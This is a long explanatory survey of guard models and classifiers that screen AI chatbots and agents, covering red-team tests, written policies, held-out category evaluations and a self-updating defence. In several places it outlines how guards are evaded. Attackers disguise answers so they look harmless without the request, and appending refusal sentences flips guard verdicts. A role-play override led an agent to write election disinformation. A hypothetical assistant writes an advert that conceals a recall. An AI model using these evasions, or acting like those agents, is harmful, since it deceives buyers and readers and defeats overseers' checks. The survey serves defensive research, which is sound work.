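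The filter may never start adapting to a new category of harm, because the monitor doesn't recognise the answer as harmful. A judge trained to spot dangerous instructions would probably have approved ChatGPT's flattering answers in April 2025. AdaptiveGuard looks for unusual forms instead, so it missed the plainly worded misinformation in Ming and colleagues' test. Their own system checks for new kinds of harmful content as well as new forms of attack, and starts an update when it confirms either.

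Even for a familiar harm, someone has to discover the first successful attack. RapidResponseBench gives each defence examples that have already worked, so its results don't include the damage done before discovery. With Fable 5, researchers at another company made the discovery. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published research on attacks and adds a summary of each method to its memory. It also collects examples from public datasets. This could help with attacks that researchers publish before criminals use them, but the system would have no information about a private attack until it appeared in the service's own traffic.

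The danger of waiting for a first successful attack depends on the harm. If an attacker gets an assistant to write one abusive message, the provider can block the method before it spreads. Peng and colleagues recognise that rapid response may be inadequate when one answer can directly cause serious damage. It works better when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, because the provider has time to interrupt the work.

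Anthropic relies on this second case in its argument about biological weapons. It expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In May 2025, it estimated that a highly effective, publicly known attack would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At the upper end, that would be 73 days a year, though an attacker would have to keep finding new methods as Anthropic blocked the old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

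## Written policies: trained into a classifier or read at run time

Rapid response can start only after someone has seen a successful attack. A written policy lets a provider start from a description of the harm, before it has collected any examples. Anthropic uses such a policy to generate training data for a classifier, so adding a new category of harm means revising the policy, generating new data and training again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input alongside each message, so in principle a provider can add a category just by revising the policy.

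### A policy for an invented category

Suppose an online marketplace has an assistant that writes adverts for sellers. Staff discover that it has helped people sell recalled products without telling buyers about the recall. The existing guard passes these requests because they are polite and mention nothing dangerous.

The staff decide to write a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including instructions, definitions, lists of what violates the policy and what is safe, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It advises against vague words such as "usually". Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The marketplace's policy is shorter but has the same parts.

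| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Read the seller's request and the assistant's answer together. Return 1 and the rule number if they break a rule. Otherwise return 0. |
| Definitions | A recalled product is one that its maker or a regulator has told owners to return, repair or stop using because of a safety fault. Concealing a recall means denying it or leaving it out after the seller has mentioned it. |
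| Violations | R1: an advert that conceals a recall. R2: a reply to a buyer that conceals a recall. R3: advice on removing labels that identify a recalled product. |
| Exceptions | An advert may leave out the recall if the maker has since repaired or replaced the product. Sellers may ask whether a product is under recall or how to get a refund. |
| Borderline cases | A seller wants an advert for an old cot and mentions no recall: 0. The maker replaced a faulty heater and the seller is advertising the new one: 0. A seller says a pram is under recall but has never caused trouble, and wants that left out: 1, R1. A buyer asks about a recall and the seller wants a reply that changes the subject: 1, R2. |

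Suppose a seller tells the assistant that the maker recalled his cot because the side rail can drop. He has repaired the rail himself and wants an advert. The assistant writes that the cot is sturdy and in perfect condition, and leaves out the recall. This breaks R1, because the exception covers repairs by the maker, not the owner. But the request doesn't ask for anything dishonest, and the advert looks ordinary when read without it.

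### Training a classifier from the policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the written policy a constitution. It lists both permitted and forbidden content, which they consider essential for avoiding needless refusals. Their constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permits questions about cooking, cleaning products and school chemistry. Requests for a fake ID also count as harmless under it, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content and other defences deal with other crimes.

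To apply the method, the marketplace would divide its policy into a list of what is harmful and a list of what is harmless. A language model without safety training would then write requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model would discard any refusals. The examples would then be translated, reworded and combined with known attack types. Finally, the staff would mix in ordinary requests, train the classifier and set its threshold.

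The finished classifier scores each message without reading the policy, so its score for the cot advert depends on the generated examples. It will probably flag the advert if those examples include sellers who repaired recalled goods themselves. But if the manufacturer did every repair in the examples, the classifier may learn to treat any advert that mentions a repair as safe. Correcting that mistake would require new examples and retraining.

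Anthropic's 2025 system used separate classifiers for requests and answers. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so the service can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. During training, it has to predict from each partial answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

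Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after token t. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows steeply when the classifier is confidently wrong. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.1 if the prediction is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. L_text measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that term.

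During training, the highest score so far gradually replaces the score at each token. This matches real use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

The answer classifier doesn't read the request, so it would receive only the advert for the cot, which doesn't mention a recall. If the request classifier let the seller's message through, nothing would stop the advert.

### Testing the 2025 system

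Anthropic built the system mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, attacks that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A person without expertise would need help with many steps, so losing some detail at each step can greatly reduce their chance of success. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. With full answers throughout, a ten-step process succeeds about 60% of the time. If only 60% of the answers are full and the rest are half-detailed, success falls to about 7%. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real effect.

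For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. A language model graded the answers by how many key points they shared with an unguarded model's answers.

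None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. No report contained more than five answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, and the most successful participant got six across all of their reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is too much for a general assistant, and a guard with a more practical threshold would be easier to get past. Some participants also exploited weaknesses in the grading, collecting points with very long answers that Sharma and colleagues believe were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

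Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, more training data and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it on 5,681 attacks whose techniques were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

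No people attacked this version during the study, so the thousands of hours of testing were on the prototype, not on the system with the low refusal rate. The practical version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.7%. A provider that adds categories to one classifier should therefore expect more refusals.

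The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the method handles an entirely new harm. Sharma and colleagues present the second constitution as evidence of flexibility, but the first already covered chemical weapons. A policy on concealed recalls would be a bigger change and would need its own generated data and tests.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the older design by disguising answers so that they looked harmless when read without the request. The cot advert also looks harmless without its request, although nobody disguised it. The paper's solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads it together with the answer as the model writes it.

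The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier screens all traffic and passes on about 10%. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the first classifier never refuses anything itself.

Paid testers attacked all three designs, this time with eight questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, with answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

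| Design | Serious attacks | Attempts | Serious attacks per million attempts | Cost relative to the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious attacks, but the difference could easily be luck because the counts are so small. Testers found two serious attacks in 226,000 attempts, and they would have found about four at the older design's rate. The cheaper design's similar result in a separate, larger test makes a real improvement more likely.

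The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's own activations. If a is the list of activations at some point in the conversation, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. The main model has already computed a, so running the probe takes almost no extra compute. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score (before applying σ) over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make a whole conversation look harmful.

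The probe screens every conversation and passes those it flags to a larger classifier combined with a probe. This takes about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier alone uses. In a silent trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 requests, compared with 38,000 at the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found no attack that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This is encouraging, but paid testers had also found no such attack on the previous design, and experts outside the reward programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

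Although the system takes little compute to run, the marketplace would still have to generate examples and train both the probe and the larger classifier to add a category. A probe also depends on the activations of one model, so replacing the main model would presumably require training a new probe.

### Reading the policy at run time

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the marketplace would supply its policy as the guard's instructions and submit the seller's request and the finished advert as the content to judge. The guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict. For the cot, it should write that the seller mentioned a recall, that the advert leaves it out, and that the exception doesn't apply because the seller did the repair. It should then return 1 and R1.

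If the guard gets this wrong, the staff can read its reasoning and clarify the policy. They might add that a repair by the owner doesn't count, and the new wording would apply from the next message. The reasoning is a useful clue, but it may not fully explain how the model reached its verdict.

The guard doesn't need to be trained on each policy because OpenAI has already trained it to apply policies in general. OpenAI developed the approach with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In training, the model labelled content under various policies and received a reward when its labels matched those of human experts.

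In OpenAI's main test, the guard received several policies at once and had to classify each item correctly under all of them. This is a strict measure, because a guard that is right about each policy 90% of the time, independently, would be right about all of five policies only 59% of the time. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had higher multi-policy accuracy than the gpt-oss models they came from and than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model.

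The lead was smaller or absent on two public moderation datasets. The guard did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on one and slightly worse on the other, ToxicChat, a set of requests to an open-source chatbot. Training a guard to read policies seems to help most when it has several policies to apply.

OpenAI found that each extra policy in the prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A marketplace with twenty policies could put them all in one prompt and accept more mistakes, or split them across several runs of the guard on each message and pay for the extra computing.

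### Accuracy, delay and cost

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks. For a new category of harm, though, a provider may have only a handful of examples.

Training also worked better in Anthropic's experiments, even with generated examples. Sharma and colleagues compared their practical classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a guard. They tried it with no examples, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't trained specifically as a guard, so gpt-oss-safeguard might have done better than these prompted versions.

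Reading the policy and reasoning about it also take time. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on one high-end data-centre chip. OpenAI recommends the smaller, 21-billion-parameter version when delay matters. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

The length of the reasoning gives a rough idea of the delay. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained similar guards on explanations that averaged about 300 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a guard would need about three seconds to write one before it reached a verdict. A trained classifier can return a score without writing anything.

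OpenAI says that the computing required makes it hard to run such a guard on all of a platform's content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all the computing. One of OpenAI's remedies is to show the user the answer while the guard is still working and step in afterwards if necessary. This would work well for the marketplace, which could take down an advert a few seconds after it appeared, but much less well for dangerous instructions, because the user could already have copied them.

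For some categories, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to choose which messages the reasoning model should read. But a new category has no such classifier, so the marketplace would have to send every conversation to the guard or select the relevant ones some other way. It could search for the word "recall", but would then miss a seller who says that the maker wants the cots back. Training a better selector would require examples, which the written policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

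A provider can combine the two methods by using the policy reader immediately and training a classifier later if the new category of harm turns out to be common. Similarly, when OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice.

### Do guards follow unfamiliar policies?

A new policy helps only if the guard applies it even when it differs from what the guard learned in training. Zheng and colleagues tried to teach this to RSafe, a guard they trained on 18 categories of harm. For each training example, RSafe receives a list of policies and writes several answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict. An answer earns part of its reward for following the required format and the rest for a correct verdict.

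Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same example. Suppose following the layout adds 0.1 to the reward and a correct verdict adds 0.9. If all three attempts follow the layout but only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average is 0.4. The correct attempt is 0.6 above the average, so training makes it more likely and the other two less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct verdict reached for a bad reason gets the same reward as one reached for a good reason.

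Once RSafe is trained, users can give it categories of harm that weren't in the original list. Zheng and colleagues report that adding the relevant policy at run time significantly improved protection against these categories without further training.

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested more directly whether reasoning helps with unfamiliar policies. They trained versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same safety data, with and without written reasoning. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

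| Training | Ordinary safety tests | Custom rules, such as a ban on tax advice | Policies for special settings, such as games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

Full reasoning raised the average score on custom policies from 84.5 to 87.8. Nearly all of the gain came from policies for special settings. These can contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. The guard then has to set aside some of what it learned in training, and reasoning seems to help it do so.

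Cutting the reasoning from about 300 tokens to one sentence of about 15 saved time and did just as well on ordinary safety tests, but it kept less than a third of the gain on the policies for special settings. A provider that checked only the ordinary tests would miss this loss.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guards on altered policies. They took records of AI agents at work and changed a permission, condition or exception in the policy, so that the same action could be allowed in one example and forbidden in another. For instance, one company's rules might allow an agent to send a document to an outside address that another's would forbid. In other examples, they kept the policy and changed the agent's actions. They also reordered and relabelled the rules so that a guard couldn't rely on a rule's number or position. The policies had between 1 and 100 rules.

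The largest version, AdaGuard-8B, judged 89.5% of its developers' own test cases correctly, and 88.4% when the policy had 51 to 100 rules. It identified exactly which rules were broken, if any, in 77.1% of cases. The results were different on DynaBench, a separate collection of custom policies from the developers of a rival guard, DynaGuard.

| Guard | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
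|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised guard did better than the other on its own developers' test. GPT-5.2, a general model, beat both on DynaBench but scored well below AdaGuard on AdaGuard's test. Feng and colleagues say their results don't establish that the skill transfers to new policies without further training.

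AdaGuard's false alarm rate changed even more than its accuracy. Judging by its published scores, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted cases in its own test and about 21% of those in DynaBench. If the marketplace saw a similar rate with its recall policy, the guard would block about one honest advert in five.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, varied the format of the content instead of the policy. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms, including a single request, a long conversation and a log of an agent's actions, then trained a small guard model to give the same verdict on every form of a case. The training data contained no custom policies, yet the guard's F1 rose from 56.7 to 74.9 on DynaBench and from 4.3 to 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a guard can tell if an agent's actions broke a given policy. Much of the apparent failure to follow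 policies may therefore have been difficulty with unfamiliar formats.

Adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, which resembled the ones in its test, then raised the PolicyGuardBench score to 70.3. This training helped little with the different policies in DynaBench, where the score rose by only 0.4 points. The score on a general test of agent safety rose by 0.1.

Results for the same guard can also vary greatly between studies. On DynaBench, Feng and colleagues report an F1 of 3.7 for the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, while Pham and colleagues report 70.4. The two groups may have presented the policies or interpreted the guard's labels differently. Either way, a published score doesn't reliably predict how well a guard will apply a different policy in a different format.

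The marketplace would need to test the guard on its own adverts, including honest ones that mention a recall or a repair. OpenAI's guide recommends testing a policy before it takes effect, to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. A few dozen cases could show whether the guard applies the exception for repairs correctly.

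## Held-out categories: do guard models recognise harms they were not trained on?

A guard that reads a written policy can apply it to a new harm only after somebody has noticed and described that harm. Until then, the provider depends on whatever the guard learned from older categories. Researchers estimate how much protection this gives by removing some categories from a guard's training data, then testing the guard on those held-out categories.

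Suppose a guard model's developers have examples of fraud, privacy violations, violence and hate speech. They delete the fraud examples, train the guard, and test it with a request for a letter that tricks pensioners into revealing their bank details. The guard may well block the request, because the privacy examples include many attempts to obtain bank details. Its developers could report that it recognises a harm it was not trained on, even though its training data included most of the request's wording and much of its intent.

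This overlap is the main weakness of the design. Neighbouring categories share vocabulary, victims and motives, so a guard model may score well on a held-out category only because a similar category stayed in the training data. The previous section's example, an advert that conceals a cot's recall, has much less in common with the usual categories.

### Removing four topics from the training data

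Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran this experiment on LEG, a small guard model that labels each user request safe or unsafe and marks the words that support its label. LEG's training data came from WildGuardMix, a public collection that sorts unsafe requests by topic. Islam and Surdeanu removed all examples of four randomly chosen topics and compared the resulting guard with one trained on the full set.

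| Topic | F1 after full training | F1 after training without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Three of the four scores hardly changed. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learned general signs of unsafe requests rather than words tied to particular topics. But the training data still included a separate topic on causing material harm through misinformation, from which LEG probably learned much of what it needed to recognise disinformation. The training data also still covered cyberattacks, private information and toxic language, which may have helped with fraud and violence.

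Copyright looks more like a new harm. A request for the full text of a novel needn't contain alarming words, and no other topic is about who owns creative work. Even after full training, LEG was much worse at marking the relevant words for copyright than for any other topic.

The F1 scores may also understate the loss. If the test for each topic contains only unsafe requests, as the labelling suggests, LEG caught about 77% of copyright requests after full training and 45% when copyright was left out of training. Such a test also can't measure false alarms.

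Another of Islam and Surdeanu's experiments shows how much LEG relies on a few words. When they hid the three words in each request that LEG had marked with the most confidence, its F1 fell from 87 to 77 on WildGuardMix's test set and from 84 to 47 on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0. LEG wrongly flagged only 5.6% of harmless requests such as how to "kill" a computer process, so it doesn't simply react to alarming vocabulary. But when a harmful request contains no telling words, LEG has little basis for flagging it.

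### Noticing that no category fits

A provider also needs to know when a harm is new. If a guard blocks the cot advert but labels it as fraud, the staff may never learn that they need a policy on recalls. A wrong label can also lead to the wrong response, such as showing a suicide helpline to someone who has delusions but no thoughts of suicide.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ProGuard, a guard model that checks text and images, to notice when the list of harm categories in its instructions is incomplete. For training, they sorted the unsafe items among about 87,000 examples into 11 broad categories and 28 narrower ones, then randomly deleted categories from the list. If the right category was still there, the guard had to choose it. Otherwise, it had to report that no category fitted and suggest a name for the missing one.

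A correct decision about whether the list covers an item earns the guard 0.5. It earns another 0.5 for choosing the right category or, if the category is missing, up to 0.5 for a good name. A separate model measures how close the suggested name is in meaning to several synonyms for the missing category. If m is the highest similarity and a is the average, the name earns

max[(m − 0.7) / 0.6, (a − 0.6) / 0.8, 0].

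Suppose the missing category is copyright and the guard suggests "pirated media". If the highest similarity is 0.85 and the average is 0.7, the two fractions are 0.25 and 0.125, so the name scores 0.25. When Yu and colleagues showed people pairs of suggested names, people's choice of the better name matched this measure more than 80% of the time.

For the main test, Yu and colleagues deleted half the categories from each of several lists, some their own and others from existing datasets. The table gives averages over seven test sets.

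| Model | F1 for noticing that the category is missing | Score for the suggested name (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 62 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 13 |

The two general models tended to force items into the remaining categories. One likely reason is that most classification tasks include the right answer on the list, so training rewards a model for choosing the nearest category and never for rejecting them all. Broad categories make this easier, since almost any crime fits under "illegal activity". Many guards can return only labels from a fixed list, so they can't report that an item fits none of them. ProGuard was rewarded during training for reporting this.

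ProGuard's F1 of 62 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "none of these" would score 67 if half of the test items belonged to deleted categories. The actual share may have been different, but a provider would need to know how often ProGuard rejects a list that contains the right category. ProGuard also scores low on naming new harms, so staff would often have to identify them themselves.

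Yu and colleagues deleted the categories only from the list in the instructions. The training data still included them, so ProGuard had already been trained to name copyright violations, for instance. The lists from other datasets are a fairer test because their category names were new to ProGuard, but they still cover mostly familiar harms. The test also uses only content that people or models have already labelled unsafe, whereas a guard facing a new harm must first recognise that the content is unsafe.

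### A held-out test for AI agents

AI agents work in steps, such as running a command or editing a file, so a guard may have to notice when ordinary work turns harmful. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) generated 9,429 records of coding agents at work for *StepShield*. In some of them, the agent commits one of six kinds of violation, such as stealing data or giving itself extra permissions. *StepShield* compares several monitors, including a general language model (GPT-4.1-mini) prompted to act as a judge and a set of 847 fixed text patterns.

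The main score measures timing, as the share of detected violations for which the first alert came at the first harmful step or within the next three. For the held-out test, the judge's prompt omitted one category's examples at a time. The judge then averaged 0.57, compared with its usual 0.59, and the fixed rules averaged 0.19, compared with their usual 0.26.

The judge's small loss is weak evidence that it can handle new harms. Felicia and colleagues removed the examples, but the prompt's list of violation types apparently stayed, and GPT-4.1-mini's general training presumably included material about data theft. The score fell much more, from 0.59 to 0.38, when they replaced the rest of the prompt with only a question about whether the step was safe.

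The comparison also uses the judge's average over all categories rather than its earlier score on the removed category. In a smaller test, the timing score ranged from 0.72 for extra permissions to 1.00 for three other categories, so the judge's score on an easy category could fall a lot and still be close to the average. The score also leaves out violations the judge never detected, so it doesn't measure whether the judge missed more of them.

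The figure for the fixed rules is even harder to interpret. The rules don't learn from examples, so holding out a category doesn't change them. Felicia and colleagues report that the rules scored below their overall score in all six categories, which is impossible if the rules and records stayed the same. The loss of 0.07 must have some other cause, and it doesn't measure how well fixed rules handle a new harm.

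### New attack types are easier

The same design can hold out an attack type instead of a harm category. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model trained to separate attacks from ordinary requests. The model caught 98.3% of attacks when its training data included every attack type. When each of five types was removed from the training data in turn, it caught between 92% and 100% of the missing type.

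The lowest figure was for the type least like the others. Three of the five types belonged to one family, so removing one of them left two related types in the training data. Some examples of the removed type probably stayed in too, because another model had assigned most of the type labels, with accuracy only somewhat above 80%.

Even so, it makes sense that new attacks are easier to recognise than new harms. Many attacks try to persuade a model to set aside its rules, so they mention the rules, the model or its developer. Hawkins and colleagues found that words such as "guidelines", "ethical" and "OpenAI" were common in attacks. A new attack type often has to use similar language, but a request for a pirated novel need not resemble a request for help with violence. AdaptiveGuard, for instance, handled a new attack type but not plainly worded misinformation. A vendor's figures for unseen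 attack types therefore shouldn't reassure a buyer worried about new categories of harm.

### How uneven guards are across known harms

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including finance, law and computer code. They based the examples on real policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies. They didn't hold out any category, but every guard's training covers some harms better than others, so the results suggest how guards perform on harms that their training covers poorly.

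Scores varied very widely between subject areas and types of harm. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on examples based on the EU AI Act. WildGuard, which was trained on the same dataset as LEG, scored 86.5 on finance but 55.0 on code. Under Instagram's rules, the 19 guards averaged 71.5 on hate speech and 27.3 on people misrepresenting their identity. A guard that could reliably recognise harm in general should have scored more consistently.

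Some of the low scores reflect what each guard was built to do. A guard made to enforce one company's policy may not be meant to enforce the EU AI Act. Kang and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard by rewriting harmful examples into harmless ones on the same topic.

Results from successive versions of Llama Guard suggest that coverage comes largely from training on more kinds of harm. Between the first and fourth versions, the average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and the score for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. But the score for hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth, and the score on the EU AI Act examples fell from 47.8 in the second version to 5.3 in the fourth.

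### When a general sign of harm is a shortcut

LEG's results could still mean that a guard learns something general about harm that carries over to new topics. Language models may contain such a signal, which later work on steering examines. But a guard can also do well on a held-out topic by learning a pattern unrelated to harm.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in WildGuardMix, a dataset that developers use to train guards to judge a model's answers. About half of its 21,286 answers to harmful requests are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "harmless". A guard trained on this data can learn that the language of refusal means an answer is safe, even though an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful material.

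Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned this shortcut by adding short refusals to harmful answers and leaving the harmful material unchanged. For comparison, they also added sentences that weren't refusals. The table shows how often at least one of three added sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard | Source of training data | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by another sentence |
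|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | AEGIS 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | AEGIS 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

GR-Train has nearly the same imbalance as WildGuardMix. AEGIS 2.0 added 5,200 safe answers, including refusals, explanations of the danger and suggestions of something safer. This probably explains why guards trained on its data relied less on the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

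A held-out test wouldn't expose this shortcut. Suppose developers remove all answers about fraud from WildGuardMix and train a guard on the rest. The guard can still learn from the other topics that refusals are safe. When they test it on fraud, the refusals are again labelled "harmless", so the shortcut gives the right verdict and the guard scores well without having learned anything about fraud.

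LEG judges requests, not answers, so it can't have learned this shortcut. But its training and test requests came from the same dataset and may share other patterns. Its score depended heavily on the test dataset. After training on WildGuardMix, LEG averaged 86.9 on that dataset's test requests and 55.3 on ToxicChat's. That fall is larger than the loss on copyright, though differences in labelling may account for some of it. LEG scored 82.1 on AEGIS 2.0, but about a tenth of those test requests were worded almost identically to a request in WildGuardMix's training data.

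Feng and colleagues weakened the refusal shortcut without retraining the guards. Because they already knew which shortcut to look for, they could find a small set of internal components that carried it and suppress them. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful answers that a refusal could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while performance on unaltered answers stayed about the same.

### What would count as an unforeseen harm

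For a category to count as unforeseen, the guard's training data should contain no examples of it, under any label, or of closely related harms. Neither the guard's instructions nor its list of categories should mention it. The test should include harmless requests on the same subject. The test examples should also come from a different source than the training data, so that the guard can't rely on shared patterns in the writing.

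None of the studies meets all these conditions. Removing copyright from LEG's training comes closest, and it caused the largest loss. But copyright was already a standard category, and the test and training examples came from the same dataset.

Even a strict test of this kind would not account for what the underlying language model learned before its safety training. A model trained on much of the internet has learned about piracy and gambling, whether or not its guard training covers them. It has probably been trained on far less text about harms that arose with chatbots, such as emotional reliance on them. Such reliance can also develop over many conversations in which no single message looks wrong, but the LEG and ProGuard tests have the guard judge one item at a time.

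Live services meet categories of harm that their developers hadn't planned for, as Sangfor did with territorial misinformation and gambling. But Ming and colleagues studied those threats because the guard had missed them. They would have left out any new harm that the guard caught from the start, so their scores understate how well guards handle new harms. A fairer test would freeze a guard on a certain date and later score it on every new category that people had identified since, including those it already caught.

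## Self-Evolving Defense: turning each failure into a stored rule

A guard with fixed weights does not get better at handling a new kind of attack with repeated exposure. Le and colleagues designed Self-Evolving Defense (SED), published in September 2026, to improve after each failure. When an attack succeeds, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented it, and the system stores the rule in a safety memory.

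SED doesn't require anyone to collect examples or write a policy, but it learns only from failures that a language model identifies as harmful, and only after they happen.

### One failure, from request to rule

In each cycle, the system searches its memory for relevant rules and adds any it finds to the prompt. The agent then carries out the task, and a judge reads the complete record. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes one or more new rules and adds them to the memory.

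One of Le and colleagues' case studies began with a user asking the agent to write a reply that would persuade readers that fraud had decided the 2020 US election. The user told the agent to play a version of itself with no content rules. SED starts with an empty memory, and in this case its search returned nothing. The agent accepted the role and wrote the reply.

The judge is a separate call to the same language model that runs the agent. It receives the request, the answer and, for agents that use tools, every action and its result. It is instructed to decide whether the agent substantially carried out a harmful or prohibited request. Here the judge marked the reply as disinformation and recorded what the user wanted, what the agent did and how the attack worked. If it had found nothing harmful, the cycle would have ended without changing the memory.

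Another call to a language model then turned the record into a rule. The call can produce up to three rules per failure. Under its instructions, each rule should cover one way of failing and include signs the agent can observe and specific actions to take in response. The table paraphrases the rule from this failure.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | A short label for this kind of role-play attack |
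| Description | Stops the assistant from accepting a role without safety rules and then producing harmful content |
| Scope | Requests to disregard the guidelines, take on an unrestricted role and write something the assistant would normally refuse |
| Detection conditions | The user tells the assistant to override its policies, describes a role with no restrictions, and asks for content such as disinformation or hate speech |
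| Responses | Reject the role, write none of the harmful content even as fiction, explain why, and help with any harmless task that remains |
| Harm note | The agent accepted such a role and wrote disinformation about election fraud |

Most of the rule concerns the form of the attack, so it can also stop a request for hate speech that uses the same role play. When Le and colleagues recorded the contents of the memory, SED had retrieved this rule 303 times and counted 289 successes. SED rewrites any rule that it has retrieved at least five times and that succeeds less than 40% of the time.

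The prompt also explains how to use the rules. A rule applies only if the request falls within its scope and seeks harmful content. Role play, urgency or coded language alone does not trigger a rule. Without this instruction, the agent might refuse a novelist who wants it to speak as a villain.

### Finding the relevant rules

The memory may hold dozens of rules, and SED adds at most three of them to a prompt. To choose them, it converts the request and the text of each rule into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the request's list, q, with each rule's list, r, by cosine similarity:

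similarity = (q · r) / (|q| |r|).

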